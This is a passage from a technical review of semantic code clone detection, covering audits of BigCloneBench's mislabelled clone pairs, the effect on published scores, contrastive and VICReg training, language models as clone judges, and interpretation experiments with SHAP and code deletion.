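That is close to half of the file-copying methods in the sample. If the pairing is random, at least one method does not perform the task in about 72 percent of file-copying pairs (1 − 0.53²). Across the other tasks, about 5 percent of the methods do not perform the task, which affects about 10 percent of pairs. Weighting these two rates by the number of pairs gives roughly 44 percent wrong labels under the looser rule. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul get 48 percent from a simpler calculation that ignores the division into tasks.

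Both figures depend on a strict reading of "copies a file". The audit's instructions exclude methods that convert the data as they copy it, or that read from or write to a stream other than a file. The original judges may have thought copying from a network stream was close enough. Roughly 44 to 94 percent of the semantic clone labels are therefore wrong, depending mostly on whether sharing a task is enough to make two methods clones. Even 44 percent is very bad for a benchmark of semantic clones.

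### What happens to the published scores

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul use ASTNN to show how the audit could change a published result. ASTNN had a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.883 on Type-4 clones. If only 6.7 percent of the labelled clones are real and ASTNN's output stays the same, its precision falls to 0.998 × 0.067, or about 0.067.

The audit alone doesn't determine the new recall, which depends on whether ASTNN finds real clones more or less often than mislabelled ones. If it finds both equally often, recall stays at 0.883 and

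F1 = 2 × 0.067 × 0.883 / (0.067 + 0.883) = 0.12

The assumption has a limited effect on F1. Out of 1,000 labelled clones, 67 would be real, and ASTNN flagged 883. Even if it found all 67, its F1 would be only 0.14. A detector that always answered yes would score 0.06 on the relabelled balanced sample. ASTNN would beat that baseline mainly by rejecting the labelled non-clones.

An F1 of 0.12 shows how far the published score depends on the labels, but it is not an estimate of how well ASTNN could perform. ASTNN learned to classify these pairs as clones because the training labels marked them as clones, and it would have learned something else from corrected labels.

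To see how many results might be affected, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that use BigCloneBench as a dataset. They concluded that wrong labels could weaken claims in 128 of them. A first pass with GPT-4o had given a count of 174. The researcher who saw the model's answers counted 137, and the one who didn't counted 125. None of the papers took a clone label to mean only that two methods share a minor task.

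They call this use of the dataset misuse and say its creators never intended it for semantic clone detection, citing a 2022 retrospective by two of the creators. But in the original paper, Svajlenko and colleagues call the benchmark "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors" and point out that no other benchmark for this existed. Although it was mainly meant to measure how many clones a tool finds, researchers who used it for semantic clones were following its creators' advice.

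### Why the labels for copied code survive

The criticism largely doesn't apply to Types 1 to 3 because those labels are also supported by shared text. The two methods in each pair have at least half of their text in common, so anyone looking for copied code would want to find the pair even if the judges were wrong about what the methods do.

The label on a semantic clone pair, by contrast, rests entirely on the judges' verdicts about the two separate methods. The pair's low textual similarity is no evidence that the methods are clones, since nearly all pairs of unrelated methods have it too.

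Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul didn't audit Types 1 to 3. They consider Types 1 and 2 unproblematic. They leave open whether pairs with 50 to 70 percent similarity have the same main purpose, but that doesn't matter in a search for copied code.

The near-perfect scores on surface clones are therefore still evidence that detectors find copied code. The audit does change how to interpret the scores of conventional tools. SourcererCC detects almost none of the pairs that BigCloneBench labels as Type-4 clones, but if about 94 percent of those pairs are not clones, it correctly rejected most of them. Part of the gap between its scores on copied and rewritten code comes from the labels.

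### What a network learns from consistent errors

Neural networks predict the labels well for methods they have never seen, so the labels must follow a rule. Apart from the judges' mistakes, two methods are labelled clones if the judges accepted both for the same task. A network that sorts methods by task can apply this rule.

A network that predicts these labels has learned to detect whether a method copies a file somewhere in its body, even when the surrounding code is completely different. Calling the labels wrong can hide this. The ability could be useful for code search, but a high score for it is not evidence that the network can recognise when two methods do the same job.

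BigCloneBench would therefore also penalise a detector that had learned the second skill. A perfect detector of methods with the same main purpose would flag only about 7 percent of the labelled semantic clones and have an F1 of about 0.13. Wrong labels can therefore make performance on new tasks look worse than it is. Sonnekalb and colleagues found that CodeBERT missed two thirds of the pairs labelled as clones from new tasks in the benchmark, but many of the pairs it missed were probably not clones.

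Wrong labels can't explain why ASTNN scores lower on new OJClone problems. A judging system tested the student solutions, and the same labelling rule applies to familiar and new problems.

The results on SemanticCloneBench also count against this view. Two answers to the same Stack Overflow question share a task almost by definition, and answers to unrelated questions usually don't, so a detector that had learned from BigCloneBench to recognise any shared task should do well there. But in Heinze's test, CodeBERT flagged the dataset's non-clones almost as often as its clones. What it learned about shared tasks seems to apply mainly to the tasks it was trained on.

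## The view that narrow training is at fault and can be corrected

Training teaches face verification software a general measure of similarity, so it can compare photographs of people who were not in its training data. Clone detectors may fail on new tasks because researchers have trained small classifiers on few tasks, with an objective that a network can satisfy without learning such a measure. If so, better training should correct the failure.

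This view is compatible with detectors matching names, sorting programs by task and learning from bad labels. If it is right, changing the training should raise scores on new tasks even if the network and its input stay the same. Liu and colleagues found that adding training tasks helps only up to a point, so the main hope is to change the training objective.

### Training on distances

ASTNN takes the difference between two embeddings and learns a weight for each number in it. Contrastive training drops this classifier and works directly on the distance between the embeddings. Kitsios and colleagues use the following loss for N pairs:

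L = (1/2N) Σ [yᵢdᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)²]

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two embeddings of pair i, yᵢ is 1 for a clone pair and 0 for a non-clone pair, and the margin m is the minimum distance that the embeddings of a non-clone pair should keep. A clone pair adds to the loss unless its embeddings coincide, and a non-clone pair adds to it only if its embeddings are closer than m.

With a margin of 0.5, a clone pair whose embeddings are 0.4 apart contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and a non-clone pair 0.2 apart contributes (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The loss is the sum of these divided by 4, or 0.0625. Training adjusts the network to shrink the first distance and widen the second. If the distances reach 0.1 and 0.45, the loss drops to 0.0125/4, or about 0.003. Once the non-clones are 0.5 apart, moving them further apart doesn't reduce the loss.

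For a new pair, the detector uses cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.5.

Kitsios and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier learns similarity only indirectly and so overfits more easily to patterns in its training data. That is plausible, since a classifier can give large weights to whichever differences separate the training tasks. But a network could also bring the contrastive loss to zero by mapping all programs for the same training task to one point in the embedding space, with a different point for each task.

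The settings that worked best also suggest that pushing non-clones apart may matter less than one would think. Kitsios and colleagues got their best results with a margin of 0.5, the smallest of the three they tried, and batch normalisation, which gives each number in the embedding a standard spread across a batch of fragments. CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so with a spread of 1 in each, two unrelated fragments would be about √(2 × 768), or 39, apart. Unless training shrinks the embeddings a great deal, nearly all non-clones are beyond the margin from the start, so almost only the clones affect the loss.

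### Three trained detectors on unseen tasks

Kitsios and colleagues tested CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, a network that places a program's tokens on a grid, keeping their layout, and processes the grid like an image. Because file copying dominates the usual BigCloneBench samples, they drew a new one with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 tasks, and compared four ways of dividing the data:

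1. Training and test pairs come from the same tasks, as in the detectors' original papers.
2. The detector trains on 22 tasks and is tested on the one left out. This takes 23 runs, whose scores they average.
3. The detector trains on all 23 tasks, and its test is SemanticCloneBench.
4. The detector trains on SemanticCloneBench, and its test is the BigCloneBench sample.

The F1 scores with ordinary training were:

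| Detector | Same tasks | One task left out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.950 | 0.855 | 0.657 | 0.632 |
| ASTNN | 0.938 | 0.773 | 0.652 | 0.427 |
| CodeGrid | 0.978 | 0.667 | 0.638 | 0.498 |

Across the nine experiments on new tasks, scores fall by an average of 0.31, or 31 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest fall as 48 points, which is CodeGrid's, but ASTNN's is 51. The new sample doesn't explain these falls, because the detectors scored between 0.925 and 0.978 when Kitsios and colleagues trained and tested them on the same tasks within it.

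All six scores in the last two columns are below the always-yes baseline of 0.667, and the corresponding accuracies, between 48.7 and 52.1 percent, are no better than guessing. On SemanticCloneBench, CodeBERT has an F1 of 0.657 and an accuracy of 49.8 percent. Its published precision of 0.961 and recall of 0.499 would give an accuracy of 74 percent, but swapping the two figures gives the reported 49.8 percent. CodeBERT therefore flagged about 96 percent of both the clones and the non-clones.

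The detectors score 19 points lower on average on a task left out of their training, and 37 points lower on a different dataset. CodeBERT is still right about 82 percent of the time on a BigCloneBench task it hasn't trained on. Kitsios and colleagues think coding style can't explain much of the difference, because both datasets contain code by many authors for many purposes.

BigCloneBench's exemplars, the sample methods that appear in every original non-clone pair, may explain more. A network could learn what exemplars tend to look like, which would help it on a left-out task but not on SemanticCloneBench. Testing on left-out tasks with non-clones made in another way would settle this.

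### What contrastive training repairs

Kitsios and colleagues then replaced each detector's classifier with the contrastive one and repeated the experiments. Accuracy is the better measure here, since a detector can raise its F1 just by flagging more pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after the change:

| Detector | One task left out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
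|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 82.3 → 82.6 | 49.8 → 84.8 | 50.9 → 67.1 |
| ASTNN | 70.8 → 70.6 | 48.7 → 62.3 | 51.0 → 58.2 |
| CodeGrid | 56.0 → 70.3 | 51.0 → 51.3 | 52.1 → 64.0 |

Average accuracy rises from 57 to 68 percent. ASTNN's F1 improves the most, from 0.427 to 0.683 when it trains on SemanticCloneBench, but most of that gain comes from flagging more pairs as clones. Its recall goes from 0.365 to 0.901 while its accuracy rises by only 7 points, and an F1 of 0.683 is barely above that of a baseline that labels every pair a clone.

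CodeBERT's improvement on SemanticCloneBench is much more impressive. With the same training pairs and the same pre-trained network, its accuracy rises from chance to five in six. This is the study's best evidence that the training is at fault.

The comparison doesn't isolate the loss function, however. The ordinary version of CodeBERT reads both fragments together, while the contrastive version embeds each one separately. Kitsios and colleagues also trained only the network's last layer, so most of what it uses must come from pre-training. In the test on Solidity code, CodeBERT without fine-tuning gave every pair a similarity of at least 0.9, and batch normalisation alone would spread such values out. The pre-trained network may already have been able to measure similarity, and contrastive training may mostly have made that measure usable. Testing the normalised embeddings without any clone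 training would show how much the contrastive training added.

Only CodeGrid improves when one task is left out; CodeBERT gains nothing, and ASTNN's F1 falls from 0.773 to 0.736. To find out why ASTNN's score fell, Kitsios and colleagues read the file-copying pairs that only the contrastive version got wrong. It had rejected 37 labelled clones, and 33 of them were not clones under a stricter definition, which requires both methods to have the same main purpose. In one pair, one method copies a file and the other also imports a security certificate. They conclude that contrastive training taught ASTNN a stricter definition than the benchmark's.

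That conclusion is doubtful. In the audit by Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 201 of 211 file-copying pairs, or 95 percent, failed the same definition. If a detector rejected 37 labelled clones at random, about 35 would be expected to fail it, so finding 33 is no sign of a stricter standard. The contrastive version did better on the other two tasks they examined, greatest common divisors and palindromes, where all the labelled clones were real.

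Results also vary a lot between tasks, and an average over 23 tasks hides the differences. With contrastive training, CodeBERT is right 95 percent of the time on shuffling an array, ASTNN 73 percent and CodeGrid 52 percent. On secure hashes, only CodeGrid does well, with 94 percent. Kitsios and colleagues suggest combining detectors that represent code in different ways.

They repeated the cross-dataset tests with OJClone in place of BigCloneBench. ASTNN without contrastive training was right 66.4 percent of the time on SemanticCloneBench after training on OJClone, compared with 48.7 percent after training on BigCloneBench. The test pairs were probably in C instead of Java, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that BigCloneBench's labels make it poor training data. Contrastive training on OJClone raised ASTNN's score to 72.1 percent and CodeBERT's from 56.6 to 79.0 percent.

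When models were trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on OJClone instead, the best F1 was 0.37, compared with about 0.12 for answering yes to every pair. SemanticCloneBench has a different task for almost every clone pair, so training on a wide range of tasks isn't enough by itself, at least with only 2,000 training pairs.

### Three language models and two examples

Kitsios and colleagues also tested three general language models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, without training them. Each prompt contained a definition of a clone, an example clone pair, an example non-clone pair, and the pair to judge. The task counted as "seen" if the clone example came from the same task as the pair to judge, and "unseen" if it came from another. In a contrastive version of the prompt, the two examples shared a fragment, to draw attention to what makes a pair a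 clone.

| Model | F1, example from same task | F1, example from another task | F1, contrastive examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Language models fall by 3 points on average when their example comes from another task, compared with 31 for the trained detectors, and Kitsios and colleagues conclude that language models generalise better. But the two figures measure very different things, because a trained detector loses every labelled pair for a task and a language model loses only one example. Each test also used just 404 pairs, so an accuracy near 68 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Llama's accuracy was 2 points higher with the example from another task.

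Two of the trained detectors' three tests used another dataset, while the language models were tested only on BigCloneBench. The fair comparison is therefore with the left-out tasks, where the trained detectors lost 19 points. Even after its loss, CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.855, well above any of the language models.

CodeBERT may have led only because it had learned how BigCloneBench labels pairs. On OJClone, whose labels are more reliable, the language models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 with either prompt. Kitsios and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised some of those programs, but BigCloneBench's loose labels are probably a major reason they scored low on it.

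### Training without non-clones

If non-clones contribute so little to the loss, one could leave them out. Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026), in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, train CodeBERT on clone pairs only. The danger is that the network gives every fragment the same embedding, which brings all clones together and is useless. They prevent this with VICReg, a method from image recognition, whose loss has three parts:

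L = λ × invariance + μ × variance + ν × covariance

The invariance term is small when clones have similar embeddings. The variance term penalises any number in the embedding that hardly varies across a batch, so the loss is high if all fragments get the same embedding. The covariance term penalises numbers that rise and fall together, since they duplicate information. Marchezan and colleagues set the three weights to 34, 36 and 1.

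Their main model, LWVIC4Code, applies this loss at every layer, weighting layer l of L by (l/L)². In a 12-layer network, the last layer counts 144 times as much as the first. Another term penalizes large changes from one layer to the next.

They used two datasets of semantic clones, both written largely by language models:

- Kamino has 78,771 pairs of Python fragments. Language models wrote them from programming tasks, and the dataset's creators kept pairs that passed unit tests and differed enough in their text.
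- GPTCloneBench has about 25,600 semantic clone pairs in Python, Java, C# and C. Its creators gave GPT-3 fragments from SemanticCloneBench to rewrite, removed surface clones with NiCad and checked the rest by hand.

The comparison model was CodeBERT with the contrastive loss of Kitsios and colleagues. These are the F1 scores, including those of a variant that applies the new loss only at the last layer:

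| Test set | Contrastive CodeBERT | LWVIC4Code | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCloneBench, C# | 0.899 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| GPTCloneBench, Java | 0.804 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| GPTCloneBench, Python | 0.777 | 0.920 | 0.953 |
| GPTCloneBench, C | 0.570 | 0.866 | 0.928 |
| Kamino, Python | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.956 |

LWVIC4Code beats contrastive training everywhere, but the simpler variant beats LWVIC4Code everywhere too, so the work on intermediate layers seems unnecessary.

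The F1 scores are optimistic because of how Marchezan and colleagues chose the similarity thresholds. They tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05 and reported the best one for each model and language. They mention no separate validation data, so they presumably chose it on the test pairs. With thousands of pairs, picking the best threshold raises the scores little by chance, but a user could find that threshold only by labelling pairs in each language. LWVIC4Code's advantage over contrastive training doesn't depend on this choice. Its area under the ROC curve, which uses no threshold, is 0.986 on GPTCloneBench, compared with 0.888 for the contrastive model.

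The contrastive model was also at a disadvantage because Marchezan and colleagues chose its non-clone training pairs at random. Two unrelated fragments are soon further apart than the margin, and the network then learns nothing from them. Training on non-clones that look alike would have been a stronger test of the contrastive method.

The test non-clones matter even more, and Marchezan and colleagues don't describe where they came from. Kamino is a collection of clone pairs, so someone had to make non-clones for it. GPTCloneBench does include false semantic pairs, according to *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Saber, 2024). The test non-clones appear to be easy to reject. DeepSeek-R1, which judged the same pairs without any training for the task, had a precision of at least 0.99 on all five test sets while finding up to 92 percent of the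 clones.

Clones that a language model produces by rewriting a given function may also be easier to match than clones written independently by two programmers. Marchezan and colleagues illustrate semantic clones with two Python functions that sum the rows of a matrix, one with nested loops and one with built-in functions. Both are named "row_sums" and take an argument named "matrix". If many pairs are like this, a detector could identify many of them by matching names, and the study includes no test with the names changed.

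It is also unclear how many of Kamino's test tasks were new. Marchezan and colleagues point out that task descriptions in the training and test data have an average similarity of only 0.16, but the average would still be low if the same 1,000 tasks appeared on both sides, because only about one in 1,000 comparisons would involve matching tasks. Judging whether a test task is new requires comparing it with its nearest training task.

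In their better test of generalisation, they train the model only on Kamino's Python code and then test it on GPTCloneBench in other languages. F1 peaks at 0.925 for C#, exceeds 0.8 for Java and just passes 0.7 for C. The language, the source of the code and presumably most of the tasks are new, yet the score for C# is only 0.05 below that of the model trained on GPTCloneBench itself. The trained detectors did much worse in Kitsios and colleagues' experiments.

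Without a score for CodeBERT's original embeddings, it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the new training. In Büch and Andrzejak's experiment, embeddings trained without clone labels did nearly as well on new tasks as the network trained with them. Shared names would also carry over from Python to C#.

### Retrieving solutions to new problems

A much older test, in *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), uses separate problems for training and testing. It divides POJ-104, the collection of student programs behind OJClone, into 64 problems for training, 16 for validation and 24 for testing. Each problem has 500 solutions. Given one solution to a test problem, a model must find the other 499 among the roughly 12,000 test programs.

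The score is mean average precision. The model returns a ranked list of 499 programs. Each correct program contributes the fraction of the list that is correct up to and including that program, and the sum of these fractions is divided by 499. If there were only two programs to find, a list with a correct program first and a wrong one second would score 1/2, and the reverse order would score 1/4. A random list of 499 would score about 0.002.

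No share can exceed 1, so a score of 0.84 means that on average at least 84 percent of the returned programs are correct. The list contains as many programs as there are clones, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. The score is therefore a lower bound on F1 for a detector that is given the number of clones to find.

CodeBERT scored 0.84 on the retrieval test when Lu and colleagues introduced it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ASTNN's F1 on new problems from the same collection never got much above 0.6, even with 89 training problems. The retrieval test doesn't require a threshold, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Pre-training on code can't explain it either, since RoBERTa, which was pre-trained only on ordinary text, scored 0.80 on the same test.

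Training to rank may explain part of it. Paulsen, Papadakis and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers*, fine-tuned several small networks for the test with a contrastive loss that compares each fragment with a whole batch at once:

−log [exp(s(c, c⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(s(c, cⱼ))]

Here s is a similarity, c⁺ is the clone of fragment c, and the sum runs over the clone and the other fragments in the batch. If the clone has a similarity of 2 and two other fragments have similarities of 1 and 0, the fraction is 7.39/11.11 and the loss is 0.41. The loss falls as the clone's similarity rises relative to the others, and there is no fixed margin beyond which a non-clone stops contributing to it.

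Their scores, with those of larger embedding models that they used without fine-tuning, were:

| Model | Use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | as it is | 0.51 |
| UniXcoder | fine-tuned | 0.86 |
| SyncDesc | fine-tuned | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Coder (6.7 billion parameters) | as it is | 0.02 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | as it is | 0.71 |
| Nomic Embed Code (7 billion) | as it is | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion) | as it is | 0.96 |
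| Gemini Embedding 001 | as it is | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning UniXcoder on 64 problems raises its score on 24 other problems from 0.51 to 0.86. The two scores come from slightly different procedures, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much. Labelled pairs can therefore teach a small network something about unseen tasks, which the experiments with ASTNN and BigCloneBench gave little reason to expect.

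Size alone doesn't produce a good score. DeepSeek Coder, trained to generate code, does hardly better than a random list, while a Qwen model a tenth of its size, trained to produce embeddings, scores 0.96. This is consistent with the training objective mattering most. Gemini's near-perfect score is harder to interpret, because POJ-104 has been public since 2016 and the embedding models may have trained on it.

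The small networks still learn narrowly in other ways. SyncDesc is UniXcoder with further contrastive training that pairs code with descriptions written by GPT-4o. On POJ-104, without fine-tuning, the version trained on C programs scored 0.75, while the version trained on Java scored 0.26, half the score of the original UniXcoder. Contrastive training in one language can thus make a model worse at another, which did not happen in the transfer from Python to C# that Marchezan and colleagues report.

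The test is also lenient. Solutions to the same problem must read the same input and print the same output, and the incorrect matches solve different problems. A model can therefore score well by identifying programs that address the same problem, without detecting that one of them has a bug. POJ-104 contains only accepted solutions, so it has no pairs that would reveal this weakness.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, tested whether models score as well after edits that don't change a program's behaviour. They renamed variables, converted between "for" and "while" loops, swapped the branches of "if" statements and rewrote increments such as "x++". CodeBERT's score on POJ-104 fell from 0.85 to 0.56. ContraBERT, which had contrastive pre-training, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

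He and colleagues then tried to correct this with further contrastive training, in which a function and its rewritten versions count as clones. On the original programs, CodeBERT scored 0.89 with the contrastive loss and 0.84 when they dropped the loss but kept the rewritten code in the training data. On the rewritten programs, however, the best model scored only 0.69, although its further training had included all of these kinds of rewriting.

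## Tests that tell the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different results when researchers change the code, the tasks, the labels or the training. The table shows what each would predict if it alone caused the drop in performance.

| Change | Matching names | Recognising tasks | Wrong labels | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names in the test code | Large fall | Fall if names identified the task | No fall | Fall unless names varied in training |
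| Rewritten test code, same names | Little change | Little change if the task is still recognisable | No fall | Fall unless training included such rewrites |
| New tasks, same labelling rule | Fall if the vocabulary differs | Large fall | No fall | Fall that better training reduces |
| Correct labels in training | Little help | Little help | Most of the fall disappears | Some help |
| More varied training or a new objective | Helps if it adds vocabulary | Helps if the added tasks resemble the new ones | Little help | Large gain |

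Wrong labels can't be the only cause, because detectors' F1 scores also fell when Yu and colleagues changed only the names, and when Liu and colleagues tested them on new OJClone problems with reliable labels. The other three explanations are harder to separate, because a new task usually brings both new names and new program structures.

### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

If a programmer turns a "for" loop into a "while" loop, then negates the condition of an "if" statement and swaps its branches, the method still does the same job with the same names and library calls. These edits would barely change the output of a detector that relied only on vocabulary, but they might change the output of one that relied on the arrangement of statements.

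CodeBERT's retrieval score dropped sharply when He and colleagues made edits like these, but they also renamed the variables, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the new structure. *Which Features are Learned by CodeBert* (2023) argues that representations of this kind rely heavily on the names programmers choose, which suggests that the renaming caused much of the drop. Testing the renaming and the restructuring separately, and then together, would settle this with little effort.

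Some researchers use genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning to search for the sequence of edits most likely to fool a detector. Such a search can make a fairly reliable detector look very unreliable. If a random rewrite fools a detector 5 percent of the time, and different rewrites succeed independently, then there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 50 rewrites will work (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This is relevant to catching plagiarists, who can keep editing until the detector misses the copy. But the search result is a poor guide to how the detector handles code that nobody wrote to deceive it, and it doesn't identify which feature the detector relied on.

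Compiling the code is another way to rewrite it. The StoneDetector team built a tool that compiles Java code without its dependencies for clone detection. Java compilers turn source code into bytecode, a lower-level form in which "for" and "while" loops usually look the same. By default, they drop comments and local variable names, but they keep the names of classes, methods, fields and library calls because the program can't run without them. For example, a method that computes an MD5 checksum still contains the word "MessageDigest" after compilation.

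So a detector that reads bytecode can still match vocabulary. If it does badly on new tasks, unfamiliar library calls could be the cause just as easily as unfamiliar program structures. Yu and colleagues' placeholder version of BigCloneBench hides more vocabulary, since it also replaces the method's own name and type names.

### Which statements change CodeBERT's answer

Another approach examines which parts of a program affect a detector's answer. Abid, Cai and Jiang (2023), in *Interpreting CodeBERT for semantic code clone detection*, did this for Java and Python pairs from SemanticCloneBench. They read a sample of the pairs, corrected the clone labels and marked how much each statement contributed to the method's core job. They then compared these marks with scores from SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output.

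SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a fragment of n statements, the value of statement i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of the other statements, v(S) is the detector's score when it receives only those statements, and the sum runs over every possible S. The formula gives the average change in score from adding statement i, taken over all possible orderings of the statements.

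Suppose a fragment has two statements, A and B, and the detector's score is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.45. Adding B raises the score by 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. With 20 statements there are more than a million sets to try, so in practice SHAP estimates the average from a sample.

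In a talk on this work, *Why P not Q?*, Abid (2024) reported that the statements CodeBERT treated as important matched people's judgement 53.2 percent of the time for Java and 58.3 percent for Python. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, guessing would match half the time, so the Java figure is close to chance. For Java, method headers had the largest average effect on true predictions, and "for" statements had the largest on false ones. For Python, return statements had the largest average effect on both.

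The importance of headers fits the view that detectors match names, since a Java header contains the names of the method and its parameters, and programmers usually name a method after its task. But a header also lists the types of the inputs and output, and a single score for the whole statement doesn't separate the effect of types from that of names. A detector also isn't always wrong when it disagrees with people about which statements matter. Someone marking the essential steps of a sorting method might leave out the header, even though the name "bubbleSort" is excellent evidence of what the method does.

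### Deleting the code that makes two methods alike

In a follow-up, *Measuring Model Alignment for Code Clone Detection Using Causal Interpretation*, Abid, Cai and Jiang (2025) intervened more directly by deleting code from 280 pairs of Java methods. They first marked the code that made each pair similar or different, separating core code from the rest. They then deleted the marked code and ran the detectors again. If a detector had correctly called a pair clones because of its similarities, deleting the similar code should change its answer.

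The researchers compared CodeBERT and CodeT5 with CodeGraph4CCDetector, a specialised clone detector, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early general language model. The second column below shows how often the answer changed in these cases. For the third column, the researchers deleted only core code and measured how often a detector's behaviour suggested that irrelevant code had influenced it. This column counts correct clone verdicts that stayed the same after the deletion and wrong verdicts that changed.

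| Detector | Correct clone verdicts reversed | Irrelevant influence |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4% | 0.77 |
| CodeT5 | 49% | 0.45 |
| CodeGraph4CCDetector | 54% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 0.09 |

CodeBERT almost always still classified two methods as clones after the code that made them clones was deleted. This would be expected if its predictions were based on the header or other names that remained.

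The same result would be expected from a detector that labels nearly every pair a clone, because its answer would rarely change whatever code was deleted. CodeBERT has a strong tendency to do this. In Heinze's tests, it flagged 63 percent of the non-clones in SemanticCloneBench as clones. Abid gives it an observed F1 of 0.71, which is little better than labelling every pair a clone if half of them are. If CodeBERT changed its answer just as rarely when the same amount of unmarked code was deleted, the original result would show little about which code it used.

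GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure needs a correction in the other direction. Its answers on the same pairs varied between two runs, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 (the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined). If this compares the pairs labeled as clones in each run, and both runs produced equally many, then about 14 percent of one run's clone verdicts disappeared in the other, though the code was unchanged. The remaining gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and CodeBERT is very large.

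Abid and colleagues report that a model's accuracy didn't correlate with how well its reasons matched people's. Of the four models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest accuracy and the best match. Such a small sample is weak evidence about models in general, but it clearly illustrates how a detector can score well for reasons people would reject.

### Names tested on verified labels

Most tests with changed names use BigCloneBench, whose wrong labels affect the results. *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection* (Inoue, 2026) avoids this problem by using FEMPD, which has hand-checked labels. Inoue asked six language models whether pairs of Java methods were clones, first with the original names and then with placeholders for method, argument and variable names. Library names stayed in both versions.

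| Model | F1 with names | F1 with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Without variable and method names, all the language models except Gemma 3 did as well or slightly better, while detectors trained on BigCloneBench did much worse. A model that processes code as text evidently doesn't have to depend on those names. The trained detectors probably depend on them heavily because their training covered only a few tasks with distinctive vocabularies. If so, the explanation based on names is part of the explanation based on narrow training. The comparison isn't clean, because the language models are much larger than the trained detectors and were trained on far more code.

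The small changes in F1 also hide larger changes in the answers. Inoue looked at what happened when two of the models could see the method names but no other hidden names:

| Change after restoring method names | GPT-4.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clones newly found | 42 | 26 |
| Clones newly missed | 41 | 84 |
| Non-clones newly rejected | 34 | 42 |
| Non-clones newly flagged | 94 | 62 |

Each model changed its answer on nearly 10 percent of the 2,194 pairs. GPT-4.1 found one more clone overall but wrongly flagged 60 more non-clones, which raised its false positive rate from 21 to 28 percent.

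These errors are related to how similar the two method names are. Inoue split each method name into words and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, so "commonPrefix" and "getCommonPrefix" score 2/3. For GPT-4.1, the average similarity was 0.34 among non-clones that the model newly flagged and 0.27 among those it continued to reject. Among clones, it was 0.33 for those newly missed and 0.48 for those it continued to find. Similar names made the model more likely to call two methods clones.

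Method names give some evidence of whether two methods in FEMPD are clones. Combining Inoue's group averages gives a name similarity of about 0.46 for clones and 0.31 for non-clones. GPT-4.1 and Phi-4 still did worse with the names, perhaps because the code already contained most of the same information and the models gave the names too much weight in doubtful cases.

The same experiment is relevant to the difference between copied and rewritten code. Inoue measured the similarity of two syntax trees as 1 − δ/m, where δ is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other and m is the number of nodes in the larger tree. With all three kinds of name hidden, every model had a lower F1 on pairs with less similar trees. For Gemma 3, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, F1 was about 0.4 lower in the lowest quarter of the similarity scale than in the highest.

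Much of that difference comes from the proportion of pairs that are clones. In the lowest quarter of the scale, 48 of 148 pairs are clones, while in the highest, 637 of 842 are. A baseline that labels every pair a clone therefore has an F1 of 0.49 in the lowest quarter and 0.86 in the highest. Recall doesn't depend on this proportion, yet GPT-4.1's recall was still about 0.19 lower on the least similar pairs. The size of that gap is uncertain because the group has only 48 clones, but rewritten code seems harder to recognise even when the labels are correct and there are no names to mislead the model.

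### False alarms and missed clones

The type of error a detector makes might also help to separate the explanations. A detector trained on loose labels and tested on strict ones should raise false alarms, because it has learned to accept pairs that share only a minor task. A detector that recognises only its training tasks should mostly miss clones, because it matches programs for the same new task to different familiar ones.

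Published results include both kinds of error. The figures below come from the precision and recall in earlier tests. Figures marked "about" are estimates from rounded scores.

| Detector | Test | Clones missed | Non-clones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | BigCloneBench, familiar tasks | 4% | 1% |
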